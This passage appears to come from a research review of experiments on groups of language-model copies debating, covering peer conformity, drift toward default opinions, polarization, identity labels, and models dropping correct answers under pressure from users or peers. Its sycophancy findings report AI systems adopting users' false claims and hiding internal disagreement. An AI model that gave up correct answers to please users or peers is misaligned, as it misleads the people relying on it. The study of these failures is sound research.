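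Clearer questions could explain much of that improvement. Pitre and colleagues examined the wrong answers and failed agreements by hand, and traced half to models misunderstanding the prompt and another 40% to ambiguous instructions. Rewriting the prompts could fix those problems even if the models kept copying each other. It could also steer the models toward an answer. In one example, the question of whether it is ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine was changed to whether the person considered the damage this might cause.

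Similar explanations would be a less reliable warning with true copies, because two copies that reached the same answer independently might well explain it in nearly the same words.

Tak and colleagues used the answer key to give each copy in a group a confidence rating that matched its actual score, and showed the ratings to the other copies. Average results improved modestly, but groups still lost good answers.

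### If a user has already tilted the first answers

Once a user's view has influenced the copies' first answers, peer conformity could spread it, but none of these experiments tested that step, so their results can give only a rough idea of what to expect. Li and colleagues had three copies of GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, debate 200 questions. Before the debate, the majority answer was correct on 152 questions and wrong on 48. Debate turned 6 of the correct answers wrong and corrected 5 of the wrong ones.

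Suppose that a user's false claims had made the first majority wrong on 88 questions instead of 48, and that every wrong majority gave the user's answer. The user effect before any debate would be 20 percentage points. If debate then overturned correct majorities and corrected wrong ones at the same rates as before, the group would end up wrong on about 83 questions with the user's claims and 49 without them. Debate would therefore reduce the user effect only slightly, to 17 points.

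If debate loses a fixed share $c$ of correct majorities and corrects a fixed share $k$ of wrong ones, it multiplies the user's effect on the first vote by $1-c-k$, which is never more than 1. That vote may already have amplified the effect compared with a single copy. Debate can amplify it further only if the user's remark also changes how often debate loses or corrects majorities.

The user's remark would plausibly cause more correct majorities to be lost during debate. A user who wins over one copy in three leaves the correct majority at two to one instead of unanimous, and Li and colleagues found that disagreement in the first answers predicted well which correct majorities would later fail. If the remark raised the share of correct majorities lost from 4% to 15%, the user effect in this example would be about 23 points after debate, compared with 20 before it.

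The same remark could make wrong majorities harder to correct, particularly if every round's prompt repeats it. But when most copies resist the user, they could bring the remaining copy back to the right answer. In the martingale model of debate, these movements cancel on average. An experimenter could test whether this happens in practice by separately counting the correct majorities that are lost and the wrong ones that are corrected, in debates with and without the user's view.

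## Experiments on whether groups of copies become more extreme in their opinions

Suppose four copies rate a proposal 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), for an average of 1.5. If a discussion brings all four to 1.5, they have *converged*. They agree more, but the group is no more favourable. If the average rises to 2, the group has polarized in the psychologists' sense. If the model would rate the proposal −1 without an assigned opinion, the average may fall toward −1, which is *drift to the model's default opinion*.

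Drift and polarization move a group in the same direction if the model's default opinion is on the group's side but more extreme. An experimenter can tell them apart by starting some groups on the opposite side, where polarization would move them away from the default and drift would move them toward it. Many computer scientists, however, use "polarization" to mean a split into two opposing camps, which may leave the average opinion unchanged.

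No user states a view in the group experiments below. In most, a prompt assigns each copy a persona or position, because copies of one model would otherwise tend to agree from the start.

### Ten copies, with and without discussion

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had ten copies of one model discuss government subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. One-sentence personas, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, gave the copies starting positions spaced evenly from opposition to support. In each round, every copy read the previous round's statements, wrote its own, and then rated six claims from 1 to 7. The ratings were combined into a score from −1 (against subsidies) to +1 (in favour). Three claims favoured subsidies and three opposed them, so a copy that agreed equally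 with all six would score 0.

Disagreement here means the standard deviation of the ten scores, which was 0.47 at the start. In the control, copies with the same personas answered the questionnaire for 20 rounds and could see their own earlier answers, but did not write or read statements. The table shows the final standard deviations. Four figures in the last column are calculated from the reported differences between the two conditions.

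| Model | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

All six groups ended closer together than they began. Discussion explains none of the change for Opus 5, whose copies converged just as much without peers. GPT-4.1's copies moved apart when they answered alone, but not when they discussed. Their moving apart somewhat resembles the experiment by Brauer and colleagues, in which students became more extreme by repeating themselves. Only Sonnet 5's copies ended noticeably further apart with discussion than without it. The researchers ran each discussion five times, so small differences in the table mean little.

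The results differed when the personas were stronger, with five copies firmly supporting subsidies and five firmly opposing them. Without discussion, every copy of the five models tested stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, only 60% of Opus 5's copies did, and their final spread was 0.18, compared with 0.41 without discussion. All the copies of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash still stayed on their sides. GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies moved from +0.67 to +0.91, but discussion probably didn't cause this move toward the extreme, because the spread across all ten copies was larger without discussion (0.85) than with it (0.75).

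In another test, all the copies started at 0 with personas that favoured neither side. After 30 rounds the spread was only about 0.03, and Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues conclude that no group polarizes spontaneously, meaning that none split into camps. A small spread can't rule out a shift of the whole group, because ten copies that had all moved to +0.8 would also have almost no spread. Okawa's copies became nearly unanimous in this way at low temperatures. The test also doesn't cover group polarization in the older sense, in which discussion strengthens a group's initial lean, because a neutral group has no initial lean.

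The researchers also looked for equations that would reproduce the copies' movements. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, the best fit was a model named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which people average their opinions but never entirely let go of their first one. In its simplest form, copy $i$ has the opinion

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{x}(t)$$

where $\bar{x}(t)$ is the group's average in round $t$ and $\lambda$ is the weight on the copy's starting opinion. Take two copies at −0.4 and +0.8, with $\lambda = 0.5$. Their average is 0.2, so they move to −0.1 and +0.5, and the average is still 0.2. If a user's remark had raised both starting opinions by 0.1, it would also raise the final average by exactly 0.1. A group that behaves like this becomes more agreed without amplifying anything.

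How divided the copies become therefore depends heavily on which model they run on. The models kept much the same order, from most to least divided, when the topic changed to a four-day working week. The setting also matters. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave the copies group labels tied to their initial stance, the spread among GPT-4.1's copies grew from 0.47 to 0.58, while no other model's groups moved further apart.

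### Testing the human theories one rule at a time

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the classic experiments in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. They modelled one simulation on Moscovici and Zavalloni's study, in which French students discussed de Gaulle. Four copies started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the same seven-point scale, discussed a question until they agreed, and then gave individual ratings again. Since no copy started on the negative side, group polarization should have raised the average above 1.5.

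The groups of copies did not become more extreme on average. Over 24 runs, eight on each of three models, the average shift was −0.09 points, with a standard deviation of 0.56. The 90% interval is roughly −0.29 to +0.11, which includes zero but not the students' rise of 0.28. In 21 of the runs, the final average was between 1 and 2, as it would be if the copies had compromised. The shift depended on the wording of the prompts, and averaged −0.44 with one version of the personas.

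Liu and colleagues then added one sentence at a time to every copy's profile, each based on a proposed cause of polarization or of its absence. To test persuasive-arguments theory, they told each copy that it found it easier to agree with arguments it had not heard before. This changed the shift by 0.19 points in the predicted direction, but the 90% interval, calculated from the paper's figures, runs from about −0.03 to +0.41, so there could be no effect or one larger than the students' whole shift.

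Telling copies that they would rather not be the one holding the group up lowered the shift by 0.23 points, the only effect the researchers considered established. Telling copies to say what they actually thought increased the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 per discussion but changed the shift by only 0.09 points, so longer discussions did not produce much more extreme opinions.

This is weaker evidence against persuasive-arguments theory than it may appear, because with 2.5 turns among four copies, at least one copy in a typical discussion never spoke, and few new arguments can have come up. Telling the copies to welcome new arguments also didn't give them any. The experiment did not test social comparison, since none of the added sentences told copies to outdo their peers. It does show that discussion doesn't automatically strengthen a lean that four copies share.

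### Drift to a model's default opinion

Copies with assigned opinions often move back toward the answer the model would have given without them. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) measured this in pairs of copies of six models. The pairs discussed 12 topics, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi, for five rounds. The researchers tried every combination of starting opinions on a scale from −2 to +2. After each round, they asked both copies for their opinions, then removed the question from the copies' context so it would not affect the rest of the discussion.

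Their statistical model divides each change of opinion into several pulls. Leaving out the smaller ones, and the fading of all of them over time, the change in the first copy's opinion is

$$\Delta x_1 = \alpha\,(x_2 - x_1) + \beta\,(b - x_1)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the other copy's pull, $b$ is the default opinion and $\beta$ is the strength of the default's pull. The second copy has the same equation with $x_1$ and $x_2$ exchanged. When the two are averaged, the terms in $\alpha$ cancel, leaving

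$$\Delta \bar{x} = \beta\,(b - \bar{x})$$

The copies' influence on each other brings their opinions closer together, but only the default moves their average. If two copies start at 0 and +2, with $b = -1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the average falls from 1 to 0.2 in one round, however strongly they influence each other.

In the actual discussions, opinions moved mostly in the first round or two. The model's default opinion was the largest influence overall, though the other copy's influence tended to be stronger in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models tested. Those two also changed their opinions least. To check that the default reflects what a model has learned, Brockers and colleagues trained an open model, Mixtral, on messages with different opinions about climate change. The opinion its copies moved toward shifted toward the opinions in those messages.

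The same drift appears in political debates. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues had agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American debate four issues for ten rounds. A language model scored their statements. With several models, the Republicans generally moved toward the Democrats, who moved little, and the neutral participants were closer to the Democrats throughout. Taubenfeld and colleagues had reported a similar convergence on left-leaning positions in 2024. But there were exceptions, such as a debate on gun laws among three copies of Llama 3.2 in which the Republican first became more favourable to gun control and then hardened against it.

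Copies may drift this way without any discussion. In the equation, the pull toward the default is just as strong for a copy with no partner, but neither of these experiments had copies answer repeatedly alone. In the control by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, copies of Opus 5 lost most of their initial differences on their own, as the equation would predict.

### Agreeing with whatever statement is on the table

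The phrasing of a statement may also make a group drift toward agreeing with it. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) studied this with the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its crew has replaced every part. They chose it because it has no scientific answer for a model to rely on. According to the study's preprint, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, groups of 140 copies of Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B held opinions on a seven-point scale and debated in random pairs. Some groups discussed the statement that the ship was still the same, and others discussed the statement that it was completely different.

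Mistral's copies came to agree with whichever statement they were given. Llama's copies came to agree that the ship was the same, but when given the statement that it was different, most ended up mildly disagreeing. A default opinion about ships could explain Llama's results but not Mistral's, because Mistral's copies ended up supporting two contradictory claims.

The researchers reject the explanation that the copies are sycophantic, meaning that they simply adopt a partner's opinion. The acceptance rates support the researchers' view. Mistral's copies accepted a partner's argument more than 60% of the time if the partner agreed with the statement more than they did, but as little as 20% of the time if the partner agreed less. Still, a copy that readily agrees with the statement in its prompt could look very sycophantic if that statement were the user's opinion.

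The simulation's rules may have exaggerated the movement. A copy could not reject an argument and keep its opinion unchanged, because rejecting it meant moving one step further from its partner. When the researchers replaced the models with simple programs that rejected every argument, most of those programs also ended in strong agreement. In a later paper, *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), Cau, Failla and Rossetti found that groups converged less when copies mostly met others who already shared their opinion.

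A habit of agreeing could also explain some of the results in Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*. Fifty copies of Llama 3.2 started with opinions of −1, 0 or +1 on a scale from −2 to +2 and read everyone's views in each of ten rounds. The average rose by 0.66 points on vaccine mandates, 0.78 on stricter immigration policy and 0.77 on climate action, but only 0.02 on regulating AI. The groups had no initial lean on average, so this isn't group polarization. A left-leaning default would hardly explain the move toward stricter immigration policy. But on all four topics a higher score meant agreeing with the proposed policy, and Brockers and colleagues found an unusually strong tendency to agree in an earlier Llama model. Repeating the discussions with each proposal reversed would show whether the copies were responding to the policy or its phrasing.

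Berjawi and colleagues also fixed up to ten of the copies at +2. With ten fixed, the others moved by 1.5 to 1.9 points, nearly to the end of the scale, compared with only 0.47 in an averaging model with the same starting opinions. A fixed minority can therefore move a group much further than averaging would, at least when it pushes in the direction the copies were already drifting. The researchers did not test a minority fixed at −2.

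### Reports of polarization

Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, simulated an online forum in which copies of a model with different personas posted in turn for five rounds, and ran each simulation 25 times. Smaller and mid-sized models moved more toward supporting the proposal and became more polarized by the study's measure, while reasoning models more often kept some firm opponents. The reasoning model o1-mini changed position toward the majority in 3% of opportunities, compared with 19% for GPT-4o.

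Their measure of polarization is the average distance from neutral on a scale from −2 to +2. It equals 2 whether everyone strongly supports the proposal or half strongly support it and half strongly oppose it. It would also rise if a group that began mildly opposed ended strongly in favour, whereas group polarization would make that group more opposed. The smaller models' movement toward support could therefore be drift or a habit of agreeing. There was no control in which copies posted alone, so the movement might also have occurred without discussion.

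Some of the political debates run by Bandaru and colleagues were among participants that started on the same side, which is the usual setting for polarization in people. Two Republicans or two Democrats debating alone rarely became more extreme. When a neutral participant joined, the pairs became more extreme in three of eight combinations of party and topic: Republicans on illegal immigration, and Democrats on gun violence and abortion. One possible reason is that the partisans then had someone to persuade, since they were prompted to influence the neutral participant. Without a neutral participant, one of the two Republicans often dropped its persona and argued the other side.

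Moral judgements provide the clearest evidence that a group of copies can differ from a single copy. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave copies of six models dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit more people. The copies rated how acceptable the harm was from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three. Nobody assigned the copies opinions, so they began with the model's own.

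When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to their death to save five others, groups of copies rated the act as more acceptable than single copies did, for all six models. Across the models, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. For GPT-4.1, the difference was significant only in groups of three. Ratings did not differ significantly when the harm was indirect, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

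Drift to a default can't easily explain this result, because the copies started from the default. Group polarization could, but only for models that already leaned toward accepting the harm. Six rounds of thinking about a dilemma might also make harm seem more acceptable, even to a copy without peers, and the single copies didn't go through six rounds. They also weren't told to work toward a shared judgement, as the groups were. Qian's copies, which also had no assigned opinions, hardly ever changed their choices in debates on political and social questions. The two results are compatible, since a rating can rise from 3 to 4 without changing which option a copy would choose.

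### Which movements would favour the user

If the copies only converge, their average opinion stays the same, and so does the user's influence on it. Group polarization would move the copies further toward whichever side most of them took after reading the user's remark. If the copies instead drift toward a default opinion, the effect depends on whether the remark changes that default as well as their first answers.

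Suppose the user's remark raises the copies' average starting opinion by $s$ points and the default by $d$. In the simplified model for pairs of copies, the user effect after $k$ rounds is

$$d + (1-\beta)^k\,(s-d)$$

If the remark changes only the starting opinions, then $d = 0$ and drift gradually removes the user's influence. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the user effect falls to 0.36 after two rounds. But when copies have no assigned roles, their first answers are already the model's default response to a prompt that contains the remark, so $s = d$ and drift has no effect.

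Drift could increase agreement with the user when copies have assigned roles. Suppose a developer tells some copies to argue against the user, and the user's remark then raises the group's starting average by only 0.5 points, instead of the 1 point it would move a copy without a role. As the roles wear off, this effect rises to 0.82 points after two rounds and approaches 1. The group would still agree with the user no more than a single copy without a role does, but most of the protection from the roles would be gone. With Opus 5, this might happen mainly in discussion, since its copies kept their assigned sides when alone but often gave them up among peers.

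A model that tends to agree with the statement in its prompt would also tend to agree with a user whose opinion is that statement. To separate this tendency from deference to the user, a control with no user would have to present the claim in the same words, as in the experiment by Kasprova and colleagues.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests single models, but experimenters could extend its design to groups. The model talks to a neutral user, a user who agrees with a claim and a user who disagrees with it. If the model gives all three the same verdict, the opinion is its own, and if its verdict follows the user's view, the model is sycophantic. In a group of copies, the verdicts given to the agreeing and disagreeing users would move closer together over the rounds of debate if the copies were drifting toward a fixed default opinion, and further apart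 if debate were amplifying agreement with the user.

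## Experiments comparing pressure from the user with pressure from other models

When copies of a model debate something the user has said, a copy may read three conflicting opinions: the user's, the other copies', and its own from the previous round. Few experiments compare how strongly each of these influences the same model on the same questions.

### The same wrong answer from different sources

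In *Not Just RLHF*, Adarsh Kumarappan and Ananya Mujoo tested Llama 3.1 8B on 400 multiple-choice questions about history, government and philosophy. They used only questions on which the model, asked alone, gave the right answer a probability above 80%. For each question, they picked one wrong answer and presented it in different ways. In one version, an impatient user insisted on it without reasons. In others, Llama read short arguments for it that three other small models had been instructed to write, usually followed by a statement that all three agreed.

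| How the wrong answer was presented | Right answer given up (%) |
|---|---|
| A user insists on it | 44 |
| Three unnamed arguments, agreement not announced | 35.75 |
| Three unnamed arguments, agreement announced | 81 |
| Three named models' arguments, agreement announced | 75.75 |
| The same arguments as the model's own earlier output | 97.75 |
| The same arguments as the output of a software tool | 98 |

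The model seems to give up its answers about 32 percentage points more often under pressure from peers than under pressure from the user. Length doesn't explain this gap, because padding the user's message to the length of the peers' arguments raised the share of answers given up only to 45.5%. The announcement that the peers agreed explains much more of the gap. Yet when the model read that three models agreed, without seeing their arguments, it gave up only 30% of its answers. The arguments and the announcement each had less effect than the user alone, but they had a much stronger effect together.

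How often the user moved the model also depended on wording. A calm statement that the wrong answer was correct, with no peers or arguments, moved the model on 64% of questions. Because that statement was also in the user's message, it can equally be read as the user's opinion. The peers' lead over it is only 12 points. On calculation-heavy science questions, even the impatient user moved the model 65.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the peers.

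The 97.75% is harder to interpret because Kumarappan and Mujoo put the arguments in the part of the conversation reserved for the model's own replies, but left the other models' names on them. The model may have treated the text as its own, or it may give more weight to anything in that position. Deliberately weak arguments still swayed it on 93% of questions when placed there, but on only 30% when they came from named peers in the user's message.

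Other models ranked the sources differently. The next table gives the same measure for four models, each tested on questions it knew.

| Model | User insists | Named peers agree | Model's own earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 76 | 98 |
| Mistral 7B | 66 | 87 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51 | 15 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 8 | 43 |

Gemma deferred to the user far more than to its peers, and Qwen hardly deferred to either. These results don't support a general rule that peers influence a model more than users do.

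Kumarappan and Mujoo took these percentages from the model's internal state, not its written answers. They ended the prompt so that the model's next output had to be an answer letter, then checked whether its internal state three-quarters of the way through the network was closer to its usual state for the wrong answer or for the right one. A second readout, at the last layer, gave the right answer on 35.5% of questions after the user's assertion and 18.75% after the named peers' arguments. The peers still had more effect, but the gap was 17 points instead of 32.

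### One correct dissenter

When one of the three named peers argued for the right answer, Llama gave up its own answer on only 5.25% of questions, down from 75.75%. When that peer stated the right answer without arguing for it, the figure was still only 13.25%. With four peers, Llama yielded on 80% of questions when all four were wrong and on 13% when only three were. It seems to have responded much more to unanimity than to the size of the majority.

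The dissenter helped less when the arguments appeared as the model's own output, reducing yielding from 97.75% to 24.5%. It also helped less without the forced answer format. The model then yielded on 68% of questions when all four peers were wrong, and on 36% when one of the four was right.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open models and found no benefit from adding a peer who gave the right answer. Seven peers first gave the same wrong answer without reasons. The researchers labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or another one, based on categories such as AI or human, model family, or an arbitrary colour. When the peers belonged to their own group, models adopted the wrong answer 16.7% of the time. Adding a correct peer from that group barely changed the rate (16.4%), while adding one from the other group raised it to 21.4%.

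The two studies differ in ways that could matter. The models in Soffer and colleagues' study conformed much less to begin with, so a dissenter had less conformity to remove. Their dissenter was also more heavily outnumbered, although in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment one correct peer among six still reduced how often Llama yielded, from 78% to 20%. The dissenter's effect may be partly specific to Llama. It is promising enough to test on copies, but developers can't assume it will hold for another model.

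Asking models to reason before answering helped more consistently. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, it cut conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of the labels.

### Where in the network the answer changes

Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 successive layers. At each layer, every position in the text has a list of numbers that the next layer updates, and the numbers at the last position determine the model's answer. *Activation patching* is a way to find where peers' arguments affect that answer. Researchers run the model on the question without the peers' arguments and save the numbers at the last position. They then run it with the arguments, swap in the saved numbers at one layer, and check whether the model gives the right answer again.

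Kumarappan and Mujoo found that the effect of the swap depended on the layer at which they made it. Swaps at layers 10 to 12 did nothing, because later layers took in information from the peers' arguments again and the model still gave the wrong answer. A swap at layer 14 recovered 38% of the lost probability of the right answer, one at layer 16 recovered 87%, and swaps from layer 18 onward recovered about 97%. The peers' influence therefore arrives between layers 14 and 18. It arrives through *attention*, the part of each layer that brings in information from elsewhere in the text. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern at the same layers.

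The user's assertion may act in the same layers as pressure from peers. On 50 calculation-heavy questions, swaps in those layers undid most of the assertion's effect. But on the humanities questions, the wrong answer overtook the right one at about layer 17 under pressure from peers, while signs of the user's influence appeared only around layer 27. The evidence for a shared mechanism is suggestive at best, since two influences can act in the same layers without working in the same way.

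A copy that gives in may still hold information that supports its original answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used facts with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. To answer Madrid, a model first has to identify the country as Spain. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Ni and Zou looked for the unstated country in models that had switched to the peers' answer, using a technique that estimates which words a layer is preparing the model to say.

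In Qwen3.5-4B, the original middle step was among the top 100 candidate words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated step. The difference was 22 points in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in a Gemma model and 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. A unanimous final vote can therefore hide information that favors a different answer, though this doesn't show that the models privately believed their first answer.

Ni and Zou also tested how much seeing its own earlier answer helps a model resist pressure from peers. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three peers on 8% of questions when it could see that answer and on 89% when the answer was hidden.

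### Is training on approval the cause?

A *base model* is a model before companies train it on example answers and then, usually, on people's preferences. If training on preferences caused models to defer to peers, base models should defer less.

Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the base and assistant versions of four models under three forms of peer pressure, using questions that both versions could answer correctly. The base version yielded at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For example, when the arguments appeared as the model's own output, Qwen's base version yielded on 92% of questions and its assistant version on 38%. Training on approval therefore probably didn't create peer conformity, and the training that turns a base model into an assistant seems, as a whole, to have reduced it.

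None of those 12 comparisons included the user's assertion, so they can't settle what causes sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, came closer by testing three open models after each stage of training. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers when the user objected, matched the user's opinions, or gave flattering or indulgent advice. Preference training increased sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After training on example answers, the models were already about as sycophantic on average as the finished versions.

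The opinion test is the most relevant here, and its results are less favourable to preference training. Base models matched the user's opinion about 72% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored it. Example answers raised this to 80–92%, and preference training then raised it further in two of the three models. In one of those two, OLMo 3, the largest later rise, from 82% to 94%, came after a further stage of training on tasks with checkable answers.

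These mixed results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory that preference training increases agreement only where agreeing answers tend to earn the highest scores. A company that rewards its model for getting users' clicks could still make it much more sycophantic than these three models. But removing approval from training would probably leave a lot of deference to users and most of the deference to peers.

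### A copy's own answer against a peer's

Debate among true copies allows a cleaner comparison between self and peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates among five copies of a model, with each copy reading its own last answer and that of one peer. When the two differed, the researchers recorded how often the copy adopted the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. Call the first rate minus the second $\Delta$. They then repeated the debates without labels showing which answer was the copy's own. The *identity bias coefficient* is the difference that the labels make:

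$$\text{IBC} = \Delta_{\text{labelled}} - \Delta_{\text{unlabelled}} = \frac{w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}}}{A}$$

The right-hand side comes from the same researchers' model in *Debate or Vote*, except that a copy now adds a weight of $w_{\text{peer}}$ for a peer's answer and $w_{\text{self}}$ for its own. $A$ is the total weight after these additions.

Suppose a copy starts with a weight of 6 on its own answer and 4 on its peer's. With labels, it adds 2 to the peer's weight and 1 to its own. The weights become 7 for its own answer and 6 for the peer's, so $\Delta$ is (6 − 7)/13, or about −0.08. Without labels, it adds 1.5 to each, the weights become 7.5 and 5.5, and $\Delta$ is about −0.15. The coefficient is the difference between the two unrounded values, about 0.08. It is positive because the labels favoured the peer, even though the copy still leans toward its own answer.

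Copies of one model have no general reason to trust a peer more than themselves. If two copies disagree, each was equally likely to have produced either answer, so without labels $\Delta$ should average zero. With labels, $\Delta$ was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, and both exceptions involved Mistral 7B. On medical exam questions, copies of Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time. Without labels, these rates were 51% and 49%, and $\Delta$ fell from 0.608 to 0.024.

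Some of that change may have come from the order of the answers, because the labelled version always showed the copy's own answer first, while the unlabelled version shuffled the two. The change was still useful, since Qwen2.5-32B's copies gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often but corrected a wrong answer only 15% less often. The bias grew in a second round of debate, but shrank when copies of Qwen2.5-7B read answers from four peers instead of one.

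A bias toward peers doesn't by itself amplify agreement with the user. Suppose one of two copies sides with the user and the other doesn't, and each adopts the other's answer 80% of the time. They will often swap answers, but on average one of the two still agrees with the user. If instead a copy adopts its peer's answer 80% of the time when the peer sides with the user and 60% of the time when the peer doesn't, average agreement rises from 50% to 60%. Choi and colleagues had no user in their debates, so they could not look for this difference.

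### Names of models, experts and friends

Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, adapted the coefficient to a system that scores political statements from −2 to +2 on qualities such as factual argument and respect for opponents. Three copies played a critical, a balanced and a charitable judge. If their scores differed enough, each judge read the others' scores and reasons and could then revise its own score. Dietrich measured how far the scores moved toward the other judges' average, both when the models' names were visible throughout and when they were hidden.

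Among copies of the same model, showing names increased the movement by 0.03 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.09 for GPT-5.2. In a mixed group of all three models, it reduced the movement by 0.03 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the copies still moved by 0.21 to 0.57 points with the names hidden. Some of that movement might have happened without any peers, because an unusually high or low score tends to be less extreme on a second attempt.

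Dietrich's test of anonymity is weaker than the one by Choi and colleagues because it hid which model had produced each score but still let a copy tell its own score from the others'. Hiding names only in the peers' comments made almost no difference, so the small effect among copies seems to have come from naming the separate model that checked facts.

Labels had clearer effects in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. Models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when told it came from their own model family, and 6.9% when told it came from another. A careful reasoner might instead follow the other family more often, since models from one family are more likely to share mistakes. Models also followed AI majorities more often than human ones (17.4% against 11.8%).

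That preference for AI can reverse when the humans are experts. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models how friends, human experts or other language models had answered a yes-or-no question. When nine experts all gave the wrong answer, the model agreed with them on 37 to 64% of questions, depending on the subject, compared with 16 to 39% when nine language models did. Friends had about the same influence as the language models.

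Bajaj and Tiganj then set one person against one language model. The models rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they moved toward the person's answer 81 to 95% of the time if the person was an expert and 28 to 40% if the person was a friend. The people were third parties, so the experiment doesn't measure deference to the user, but it suggests that a user who claims expertise could outweigh a disagreeing copy where another user would not. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, a 2026 study, similarly found that labels of authority can pull models toward an answer whether or not it is correct.

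### An inference about copies that have read the same opinion

None of these experiments combined a user's assertion with answers from copies that had read it, so any conclusion about that case is an inference. The peers in *Not Just RLHF* were different models following scripts, and there was only one round. About one in five of their arguments accidentally supported the right answer. On questions without such arguments, the named peers swayed Llama 85% of the time, compared with 76% across all questions, so the 76% figure probably understates how often a consistent group could sway it.

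Suppose three copies each give in to a user's false claim on 44% of questions, and a fourth copy then reads their answers. If the three give in independently, they all side with the user on only 9% of questions. On the rest, the fourth copy reads at least one answer that disagrees with the user, and debate may well reduce the user's influence. But if the three give in on the same questions, they all side with the user on 44%. On those questions, the fourth copy sees the user and all three copies support the false claim, which could make it even more likely to agree.

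Removing labels wouldn't solve this, because the answers would still reflect the user's opinion. Telling the copies that their peers are the same model might make the problem worse, if they trust their own model family more. Hiding the user's opinion from one copy, as Christian and Mazor did, could give the group a dissenter. That copy will usually disagree with the user when the user is wrong about something the model knows and agree when the user is right, so the developer wouldn't need to know the right answer in advance or order a copy to object.

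## Experiments on copies that review, judge or revise each other's work

When one copy reviews another's draft, the copies don't vote on the answer, and the user sees only the writer's final version. If the user has talked the writer into a mistake, the review corrects it only if the reviewer objects and the writer then changes to a better answer, and either step can fail on its own.

### Criticism that the writer ignores

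In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both steps on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems, using copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. In the pipeline, one copy planned, a second wrote the solution and a third reviewed it before submission. In the shared discussion, three copies worked on one answer and could submit it only when all three approved. A separate grader marked each submission right or wrong, and a group that failed could try again. For comparison, a single copy also attempted the problems, with the same chance to retry. The table gives percentages.

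| | Single copy | Pipeline | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at the first submission | 57 | 73 | 79 |
| Problems solved in the end | 79 | 85 | 89 |
| Objections that pointed to a real error | – | 86 | 64 |
| Answer changed after a justified objection | – | 34 | 94 |
| Right answer kept after a mistaken objection | – | 92 | 71 |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often than the critics in the discussion, yet the solver kept its answer after two-thirds of the justified objections. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference between the designs comes from their rules, since an answer in the discussion needs unanimous approval and can hardly stay unchanged after an objection. The pipeline used about 8 times as many tokens as the single copy, and the discussion used about 13 times as many.

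Yang and colleagues then tried to get the solver to act on criticism more often. When the prompt required it to acknowledge each criticism, it changed its answer after only 18% of justified objections, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. A solver can meet that requirement by writing that it has considered the point and submitting the same answer again. Putting the criticism directly into the text the solver was working from raised accuracy to 86%. The researchers take this as a sign that solvers follow criticism more readily when it is presented more directly. But the solver still changed its answer after only 23% of justified objections, more than with forced acknowledgement but less than in the original pipeline, so the accuracy gain over that pipeline probably has another cause.

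These problems did not include a user's opinion. If they had, the pipeline would have tended to preserve the solver's first answer. A solver that had adopted the user's mistake would often have ignored a reviewer's correction, and one that had resisted the mistake would usually have ignored a reviewer that sided with the user.

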